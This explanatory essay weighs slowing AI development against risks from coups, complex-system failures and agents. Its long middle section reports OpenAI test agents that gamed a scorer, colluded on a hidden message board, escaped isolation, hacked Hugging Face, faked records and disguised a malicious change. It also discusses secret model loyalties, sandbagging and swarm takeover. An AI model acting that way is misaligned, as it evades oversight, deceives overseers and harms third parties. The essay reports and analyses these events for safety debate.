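The danger from terrorists and criminals grows as more people get access to powerful AI, but the danger from people who already lead a government, an army or an AI company may grow when very few others have access.

In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader could seize power without the consent of soldiers, officials and engineers if AI systems could do their work. Today, anyone who seizes power needs these people, and they can refuse. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

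Davidson and his co-authors identify three things that would make such a coup easier. Institutions might replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to the person in charge rather than to the law. Someone might build a secret loyalty into a model during development, so that it seems to serve its users until the coup begins. Or a few people might keep exclusive access to AI that outperforms top human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three routes to power: a military coup, a private group that builds its own AI-controlled force, and an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle checks and balances.

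No current AI system could replace an army. But Anthropic reports that one Claude subscriber, probably a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service, built a platform to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. At his request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes reports on individuals. A project of that size would once have taken a team of engineers, any of whom might have objected or told a journalist. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local models, so it can operate without Claude.

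Secret loyalties are more speculative. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden goals, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody has established that such tampering would work in practice, and some experts expect security measures to prevent it. A would-be dictator would also face courts, rival companies and other parts of the state, but these are an effective defence only if they have capable AI of their own. Restricting the strongest models to a few people makes terrorism harder, but it also makes a coup easier unless those people include some whose job is to check the powerful, such as legislators and independent auditors.

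### What extra time would change

A slowdown would delay the point at which many people have the means to carry out a terrorist attack. Suppose a million people have the means, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is then about 10% a year. With only a thousand capable people, it is 0.01%. If a slowdown held the number at a thousand for two more years, it would avoid nearly all of the 18% risk that a million capable people would pose over that time. Afterwards the risk would rise to 10% a year, or to 1% if defenders had used the delay to cut the success rate to one in a hundred.

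A slowdown would leave existing models in use. Apart from one case of illicit copying, the misuse that Anthropic reported in September 2026 did not involve its most powerful models. Attackers can also use open-weight models, and Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over when another laboratory trains its own model on Claude's answers. A slowdown therefore seems more valuable in biology than in hacking. Beginners in biology still struggle with laboratory work, and each new generation of models may remove some of the errors that hold them back. In hacking, existing models are already useful to criminals, and fixing software flaws faster would probably do more good than slowing the development of more advanced models.

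In Davidson's account, fast AI progress is one of the risk factors for coups because it can put a leader far ahead before anyone reacts. Suppose rivals need six months to copy whatever the leading company achieves. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, the leader's models can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as its rivals' models can. If it doubles every eight months, the ratio falls to 1.7. This benefit of slowing down disappears if copying slows by the same proportion. A slowdown would also give auditors more time to search each model for hidden loyalties. But a slowdown that exempted a single government project would give that project's leaders the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

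## Why complex technical systems fail, and what AI agents add

Disasters can also happen when nobody means harm and every organisation involved is fairly competent. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Another instrument suggested the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

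Perrow traced such accidents to two properties. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot see. It has tight coupling when a failure spreads faster than people can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Universities are complex, but their coupling is loose enough that staff usually have time to fix a timetabling mistake. Perrow thought some serious accidents were inevitable in systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants, however hard people tried to prevent them, so he called them "normal". Extra safety devices might not help, because each is one more part that can interact with the rest.

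Perrow also thought that managers of such systems faced contradictory requirements, because complexity calls for people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control and drilled responses. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because no organisation could run them safely enough.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, asked why some organisations had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory suggested. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and US Navy aircraft carriers, where jets land about once a minute on a crowded, moving deck. These high-reliability organisations trained constantly, had several people watch the same operation and rewarded staff who reported their own mistakes. Orders normally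 came from the top, but in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most, and on a carrier even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The organisations seemed to combine central control with local judgement, which Perrow had thought impossible.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a string of near misses, although there had been no accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support high reliability theory. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal to take off instead. Nuclear-armed fighters were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

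Both theories are hard to refute, because after an accident Perrow's supporters can call it inevitable and their opponents can say the organisation was not reliable enough. The Berkeley group mostly studied organisations that had years of experience with slowly changing technology and enough money to put safety ahead of output. AI companies produce new models every few months and compete to sell them, which makes it harder for them to copy the habits of aircraft carrier crews.

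### Three failures, from seconds to days

In "The Fragile World Hypothesis" (2020), David Manheim extends this kind of argument from single plants to whole societies. He argues that complexity can itself cause catastrophe, whereas Bostrom feared particular destructive inventions. Companies and governments link systems together and remove spare capacity to save money, until a failure in one system can bring down many others. Banning a single technology would not remove this danger.

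Links can also make a society safer, as when a country with a failed harvest imports food. The effect depends largely on whether the parts can replace one another. A factory that needs all of its ten suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, has a 9.6% chance of stopping that year. If it needs only one part, and either of two such suppliers can provide it, the chance falls to 0.01%. But if both suppliers depend on the same software, one fault can stop both.

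Three well-documented failures show how quickly such faults can spread:

| Failure | How long it lasted | Damage | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | About 20 minutes, from 2:41 p.m. in New York | Almost $1 trillion in share value, most of it soon recovered | A five-second automatic halt in futures trading, after which buyers returned |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | 45 minutes, from 9:30 a.m. in New York | More than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute | Staff disconnected the system |
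| CrowdStrike update, 19 July 2024 | 78 minutes, from 04:09 UTC, then days of repairs | 8.5 million computers; an estimated $5.4 billion for large US companies | CrowdStrike withdrew the update, and customers repaired machines |

The flash crash began after a US investment firm started a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to supply 9% of trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Prosecutors later charged a British trader who had placed large fake orders that day, and economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

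At Knight Capital, a US brokerage, a technician installed new trading software on seven servers and missed the eighth. Signals meant for the new software activated old code on that server, which kept placing orders it had already filled. The system had sent automatic emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as an alarm. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven correctly updated servers, which made those malfunction too. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they responded reasonably to a situation they did not understand and made it worse.

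A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software made customers' Windows computers crash whenever they restarted. Withdrawing the update did not fix these machines, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that the failure grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies and government offices. The failure fits Perrow's warning about safety devices, because the software that caused it was meant to protect the computers.

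### A shared part that takes months to replace

A weakness in a shared part can also leave people time to act, though perhaps not enough. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses that had always existed in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and kept their methods secret. Newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to finish adopting these standards in several years but now aim to do so in the first half of 2027. So even two rich companies that learned of the problem before almost anyone else need months to replace the affected parts.

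The US National Security Agency had called for a faster change three days earlier. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages and that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to swap one algorithm for another as the real measure of readiness. In Perrow's terms, that ability loosens the coupling because an algorithm can fail without breaking everything built on it, though it cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied.

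### An impossible test and a message board

Software in the three outages followed fixed instructions. AI agents can look for routes that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Agents worked on isolated virtual computers without internet access and were not supposed to contact one another, but they could fetch software from a shared internal store. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

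Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. The main model involved was an internal prototype trained to be persistent and to collaborate. When agents could not finish a task legitimately, they started looking for ways to cheat.

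OpenAI had warnings before the agents got onto the internet. In May, agents in earlier training runs began leaving notes for one another in the software store, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. OpenAI admits in its technical report that these staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity broke the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had set up a new board and found a way onto the internet.

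On 10 July an agent found and shared login credentials for Hugging Face that users had exposed online. Over the next three days agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. This gained them nothing. Most already had the right flag. They had read that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong method, but OpenAI's version never checked the method.

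Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous agents, but the company did not know whose they were. Its staff tried to analyse the 17,000 logged events with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so they used an open-weight model instead. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, when agents were breaking into its own research network. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

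### What METR found

Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. It concludes that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked, rather than for answers to steal.

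The agents also organised themselves. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for some time before the attack, more than 90% took part. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI found that some refused, and that another hesitated but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO". METR found faked entries in about 7% of the records it examined. These were small tests, and when agents wrote about tampering with their records, the aim in the cases METR saw was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But at least one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, which METR considered plainly deceptive.

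METR had about 1,300 records to review, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Its team could not read them all, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model sometimes described the agents' actions too charitably, and METR could not rule out that it was being deliberately deceptive. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

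The incident fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity well. Impossible tasks, a persistent model, training in teamwork and a shared store together produced something that OpenAI had not foreseen. The incident fits tight coupling less well, because OpenAI had its June alert two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That calculation benefits from hindsight, and an alert does little good if staff let the run continue. OpenAI's new rules are closer to the practice on an aircraft carrier, since staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

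OpenAI's agents had caused trouble elsewhere too. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports on a wider review by the company. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, and Hugging Face is the most severe case so far, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). Some of the other cases involved only unintended internet use. Nolan's *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (2026) reports that outside researchers linked OpenAI's agents to attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

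### Why communication matters

A calculation shows why the message board was so important. Suppose two barriers separate agents from the internet, and each agent has a 1% chance of getting past each barrier. Each agent then has a 0.01% chance of passing both, so if 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one gets out is about 11%. If they share discoveries, one agent can find a way past the first barrier and another a way past the second, which raises the chance that at least one gets out to more than 99.99%.

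With five such barriers, agents working separately would almost certainly fail, while a group that shares what it learns would still almost certainly succeed. A real group would do worse than the one in this example, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things and people may repair a barrier after the first breach. But the example shows that several independent controls, which OpenAI recommends, work much better if agents cannot pool what they learn.

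### Could a swarm seize the internet?

In his September essay, Amodei worried that in six to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked devices) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be between March and September 2027.

Some evidence supports him. At the recent rate of progress, AI will complete tasks about three times as long in six months, and eight times as long in a year, as it can now. The July agents found previously unknown software flaws and used hijacked services to launch further attacks. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), the security executive Rahul Madduluri argues that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. CrowdStrike's accident makes this plausible,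 since one supplier disabled millions of computers in little more than an hour.

But a botnet that covered the entire internet would be far larger than any known one. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, reports that the 2016 botnet Mirai peaked at over 600,000 devices and that four networks police acted against in March 2026 had infected more than three million. Well over ten billion devices are online, so three million is less than 0.03% of them. Damage of $200 billion would be about 37 times the estimated loss to large US companies from the CrowdStrike failure. Numa Dhamani, a machine learning specialist at the security firm iVerify, told Sabin that the internet's varied networks and technologies make a complete takeover nearly impossible.

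Amodei's inference also assumes that a swarm could survive without its developer. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers. When many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, the attack quickly faded. A persistent swarm would need computing power that its developer could not switch off. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, that an agent might rent or hack outside hardware. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, imagines agents that earn money to buy their own computing power, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Neither scenario has happened at scale. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, calls the need for computing power a "leash" that ordinary botnets do not have.

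Misalignment may not stay at July's level either. In OpenAI's later tests, the instructions and software that surround its public models reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Critics such as Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blame the July attack on negligence rather than exceptional ability. If they are right, better precautions could have prevented the attack, but the next careless company may have a more capable model.

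On this evidence, a takeover of the entire internet by September 2027 looks unlikely. A swarm that causes billions of dollars in damage through a few shared suppliers is much more plausible, and would be serious enough to justify preparation.

### Slower development or tighter limits

Advanced AI did not cause the three outages, so slowing its development would not have prevented them. Limits on speed and connection would have helped more. After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced automatic pauses for individual shares, and CrowdStrike now releases this kind of update in stages, so that a fault should show up before it reaches everyone. But staged releases leave some customers without new protection for longer, and an agent without internet access can do less useful work.

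Separate software stores, narrower permissions, working monitors and a rule for stopping suspicious runs would also have made the July attack less likely, whatever the pace of development. But people need time to build such limits and test them against each new model. OpenAI had tested its isolation system, and its agents still found previously unknown flaws in it. The company held back part of its frontier training while it strengthened its defences, in effect using a slowdown to put tighter limits in place.

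The case for slowing down is strongest where repairs take a long time whatever people do. Suppose an industry needs 18 months to replace a weak form of encryption, and attackers with AI will be able to break it in 12. If slower AI progress pushed that to 24 months, the industry would finish in time. The delay helps only if the attackers' models slow down too. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies had joined a call in August to strengthen defences during "the defenders' window" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). A slowdown could shorten that window if it held back only the companies that look for weaknesses to report them.

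## The case for slowing down without stopping

People can support a slowdown without believing that disaster is likely. Many believe only that safety work takes an unknown amount of time, and that it would be reckless to have no way of getting more. Carlsmith argues more generally that before developers build each new generation of AI, somebody has to work out how to keep it safe. If that work isn't finished in time at any stage, people may lose control of what they build next. A civilisation that can't slow down therefore survives only if the work is always finished in time.

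Being able to slow AI development would help even if it didn't always work. Suppose development passes through ten stages, each with a 5% chance that the safety work won't be ready in time. A civilisation that can't slow down has about a 60% chance of getting through all ten. If it could slow down successfully in half of these emergencies, its chance would rise to about 78%. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who accepts that such emergencies could happen, but opposes all restraint, is in effect planning to die in them. His argument doesn't apply to people who think the danger is imaginary, and he doesn't try to persuade them.

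Carlsmith doesn't want development to stop for good, because delay does harm too. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, he calculates that another year of delay would need to lower the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. He expects researchers to manage that easily for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. He therefore objects to keeping restraints in place until there is a formal proof of safety or near-total consensus. He prefers a series of checkpoints, with a safety standard at each and a procedure for letting developers continue once they meet it.

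Carlsmith also doubts that restraint could last for decades. By one estimate he cites, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on algorithms, with fewer chips. But research on algorithms is much harder to detect than a data centre, and he finds the surveillance needed to rule it out frightening.

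Carlsmith builds on Katja Grace's argument that a race is not inevitable. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if country A builds superintelligence first, 60% if country B does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose A values a future it leads at 100, one that B leads at 50, a shared one at 75 and extinction at zero. If B holds back, A can expect 67.5 from holding back too and 50 from rushing. If B rushes, A can expect 20 from holding back and 35 from rushing too, if each is equally likely to win. Each country does best by copying the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt. A government that publicly assumes its rival will race can therefore cause one. But a leader who doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever the other side does.

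### What the companies' employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could slow all frontier AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they argue that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society "may need the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone, and nobody has the tools to slow them all. The signatories do not ask for a slowdown now or specify what the tools should be.

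The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei with four of Anthropic's other co-founders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 names the next day and noticed that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. He also reproduced a tally that Andrew Trask had made on the first evening:

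| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares of staff who signed are a poor guide to what employees think. Some had probably not heard of the statement by that evening, and others may have agreed with it but preferred not to sign. Still, about 96% of the listed staff had not signed, so the statement can't be taken to represent the workforce's views. The signers' seniority is more informative, since they know what their companies are about to build.

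OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerated enough. Anthropic cited its own research on recursive self-improvement as a reason to prepare.

The signatories want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wants companies and countries to agree to slow it. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another colleague signed but opposes stopping. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

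Critics suspect that such statements are marketing, or an attempt to get rules that favour large companies. The programmer Robert O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that he signed because he agrees with the text, and that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He may well be right about them, but sincere people can support rules that help their employer, so each proposed rule needs checking for that effect.

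### Amodei asks for a slowdown now

By early September some of the signatories had gone further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards.

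In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models now. Two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that more capable agents with the same misalignment could cause a catastrophe. The two concerns depend on each other, because slower progress would give companies time to correct the misbehaviour, and faster progress would be less alarming if models reliably did what people intended.

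Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, as Anthropic promised to do at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

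ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of the third step. Amodei thinks the most feasible is a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint rules for testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. He argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress, and compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. The comparison is weakest on verification, since training runs are easier to hide than missiles. Amodei accepts that, until such an agreement exists, democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

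The heads of rival companies backed Dario Amodei within nine hours of his essay's publication, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. He had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause but had not joined the industry's own calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access, in a reply quoted by Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct that evening but said the details needed work.

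None of these replies specified a speed. The companies were under pressure to respond. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned that week and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and congressional elections were less than two months away. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged the two companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The challenge was fair, and Altman accepted part of it, saying that OpenAI could start on safety work without new legislation or an antitrust exemption.

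### Four ways to set a limit

Supporters of pacing still have to decide what to limit. About a week after the employees' statement, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four options for the US government. The paper describes them as tentative and predicts that some companies will look for ways around them.

| What the government limits | Example | How auditors check | How a company might evade it |
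|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement in frontier models | All computing power goes to serving customers | Inspect what the chips are doing | Stockpile training data for later |
| Computing power for research | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Inspect records and make sure the safety work is public | Get training data back from a friendly customer |
| AI's help with AI research | Only models at least nine months old may help | Review what staff use each model for | Pass research off as testing or safety work |
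| Risk of catastrophe | At most 1% a month for each company | Ask several outside assessors for estimates | Put pressure on the assessors |

The first option amounts to a pause, and the AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap. The second leaves a company 5% of its computing power for improving its models. Safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable, since many projects do both. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results, and most of the code, from research done with the computing power set aside for safety. A company that used this safety share to improve its products would pay the full cost and hand the benefits to its competitors. But companies might keep their newest methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less useful. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety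 share of about 5% and raising it if the research proves worthwhile.

Auditors would also need to measure whether models were improving more slowly. A company could train a model to do badly on the tests, a practice researchers call sandbagging. The paper expects auditors to catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI systems review the company's research. The AI review is only as good as the reviewing model, a problem METR had already encountered when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

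The nine-month rule would have the largest effect when progress is fastest. At the recent pace, with task length doubling every four months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about a fifth as long as the newest model can. If the doubling time were eight months, it could handle tasks almost half as long. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development could therefore accept the rule and, by their own reckoning, give up little. The rule would also delay when a misaligned model became capable enough to tamper with its successor's training.

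The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly rather than fix the split of computing power. A fixed split gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety research. A limit on risk would also reward a company for withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer but more expensive design.

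Their example shows how much risk they think people may have to accept. In it, AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost every mental task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Pacing might lower that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Split among three companies, the 40% risk comes to roughly 1% a month each. They call this enormously high and compare it with the US limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

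A monthly limit on risk also allows more total risk if the slowdown works, because development takes longer. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk of causing a takeover every month, the chance of a takeover within 18 months is 42%. If pacing stretches the same progress over 30 months, the chance rises to 60% under the same limit. Regulators would have to lower the monthly limit as development slowed, or set a limit for the whole period.

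Risk estimates also depend on judgement, which a government could abuse. Assessors under political pressure might conclude that a company the president dislikes is too dangerous, and nobody could easily prove them biased. A limit set as a fixed share of computing power applies equally to everyone. After a summer in which the Trump administration held back models under few published rules, the risk of abuse is a strong reason to start with the simpler limits.

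The AI Futures Project thinks the government could order a crude pause today, but that preparation would make pacing cheaper and more effective. Its members agree that aggressive pacing should begin around the time AI can do all software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether it should begin now, but all favour immediate trials, for example reserving 5% to 20% of computing power for safety research.

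They see these domestic limits as a possible route to their larger plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. *Plan A* calls for the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown before either adopts serious domestic regulation. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios that development would then take perhaps a decade instead of one year. In the later proposals, they put domestic regulation first because the United States can regulate its own companies without China's consent, but they estimate that such rules alone could gain at most about a year.

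### Does careful wording hide the danger?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the employees' statement came from people who fear AI most. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, called it progress but accused its drafters of "softpedaling". He says experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. He argues that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

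Soares also objects to the phrase "emerging risks" because a lawmaker might take it to mean AI agents that escape from a test, while some signatories mean machines that replace humanity. He would instead have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

Mowshowitz prefers that sentence too, but thinks the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. He defends the drafters' decisions to ask for preparation instead of action, to write "pace" instead of "pause", and to leave the size of the danger open. People who disagree about how great the danger is can still agree that they might need a way to slow AI development. Diplomacy, monitoring and technical tools take a long time to develop, so waiting for everyone to agree on the danger could mean having no way to slow down when it arrives.

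The July statement's wording did attract senior people, and two leading companies endorsed it. It also left out what some of their staff believe. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in September Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. A legislator who had read only the July statement would not have guessed this and might have felt less urgency. Amodei signed a request for an option in July and was calling for an actual slowdown less than seven weeks later, which Mowshowitz's side can cite as evidence that mild statements lead to stronger ones. It is weak evidence, because Amodei attributes the change to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack.

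Some critics think even Amodei's later position is far too mild. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), compares AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, when he believed the only safe choice was to stop the car. After Anthropic announced its 14-day wait before new models may help with AI research, he changed the figure to 85. At the current doubling time, task length grows by about 8% in 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, and task length grows by roughly 40% to 70% in that time.

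## The case for stopping

Driving more slowly through Häggström's fog helps only if the driver will see the edge in time to brake. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares works, doubt that AI developers will. They argue:

1. Nobody knows how to make an AI system far more capable than people pursue goals that are safe for people.
2. A company that built one anyway would probably give it dangerous goals by accident, and nobody could correct it afterwards.
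3. Slower progress postpones that day, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will have found a solution by then.
4. Governments should therefore stop development before that point and let it resume only once a solution exists.

The first step rests on how companies make models. Aaron Scher and three MIRI colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that engineers don't write a model's goals line by line, and that nobody can interpret most of its parameters or edit a chosen goal into them. Companies have also failed at easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie about it. The attack on Hugging Face, eight months after the paper came out, was a larger failure. MIRI expects the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could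 not recover from a failure, which would rule out learning by trial and error.

How much a slowdown would achieve depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose superintelligence is five years away at full speed, and researchers have a fixed chance each year of finding a reliable way to align it. The table gives the chance that they find one in time.

| Yearly chance of a solution | Full speed (5 years) | Half speed (10 years) | 50-year halt |
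|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 78% |
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 3% | 14% |

If the yearly chance of a solution is 30%, halving the speed removes most of the danger, and a 50-year halt wastes decades. At 3%, superintelligence would probably still arrive before a solution at half speed. At 0.3%, even 50 years would probably be too short, which is a reason to end a halt when a solution is found instead of on a set date. The table is based on the assumption that researchers would learn as much from today's models as from better ones. If they would learn less, a halt looks less attractive.

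### How much danger justifies a halt

Many safety researchers place themselves nearer the top row, partly because they expect AI to do much of the alignment research. MIRI's researchers reply that AI may become too dangerous to rely on before it is capable enough to solve alignment. There could be a range in which AI is both capable enough to help and safe enough to use, since people can sometimes check an answer they could not have found. But researchers have nothing like a mathematical proof checker for testing a proposed alignment method.

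MIRI also argues that readers needn't share its pessimism to support stopping. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at everything. Scher and his colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, because regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on risks hundreds of times less likely.

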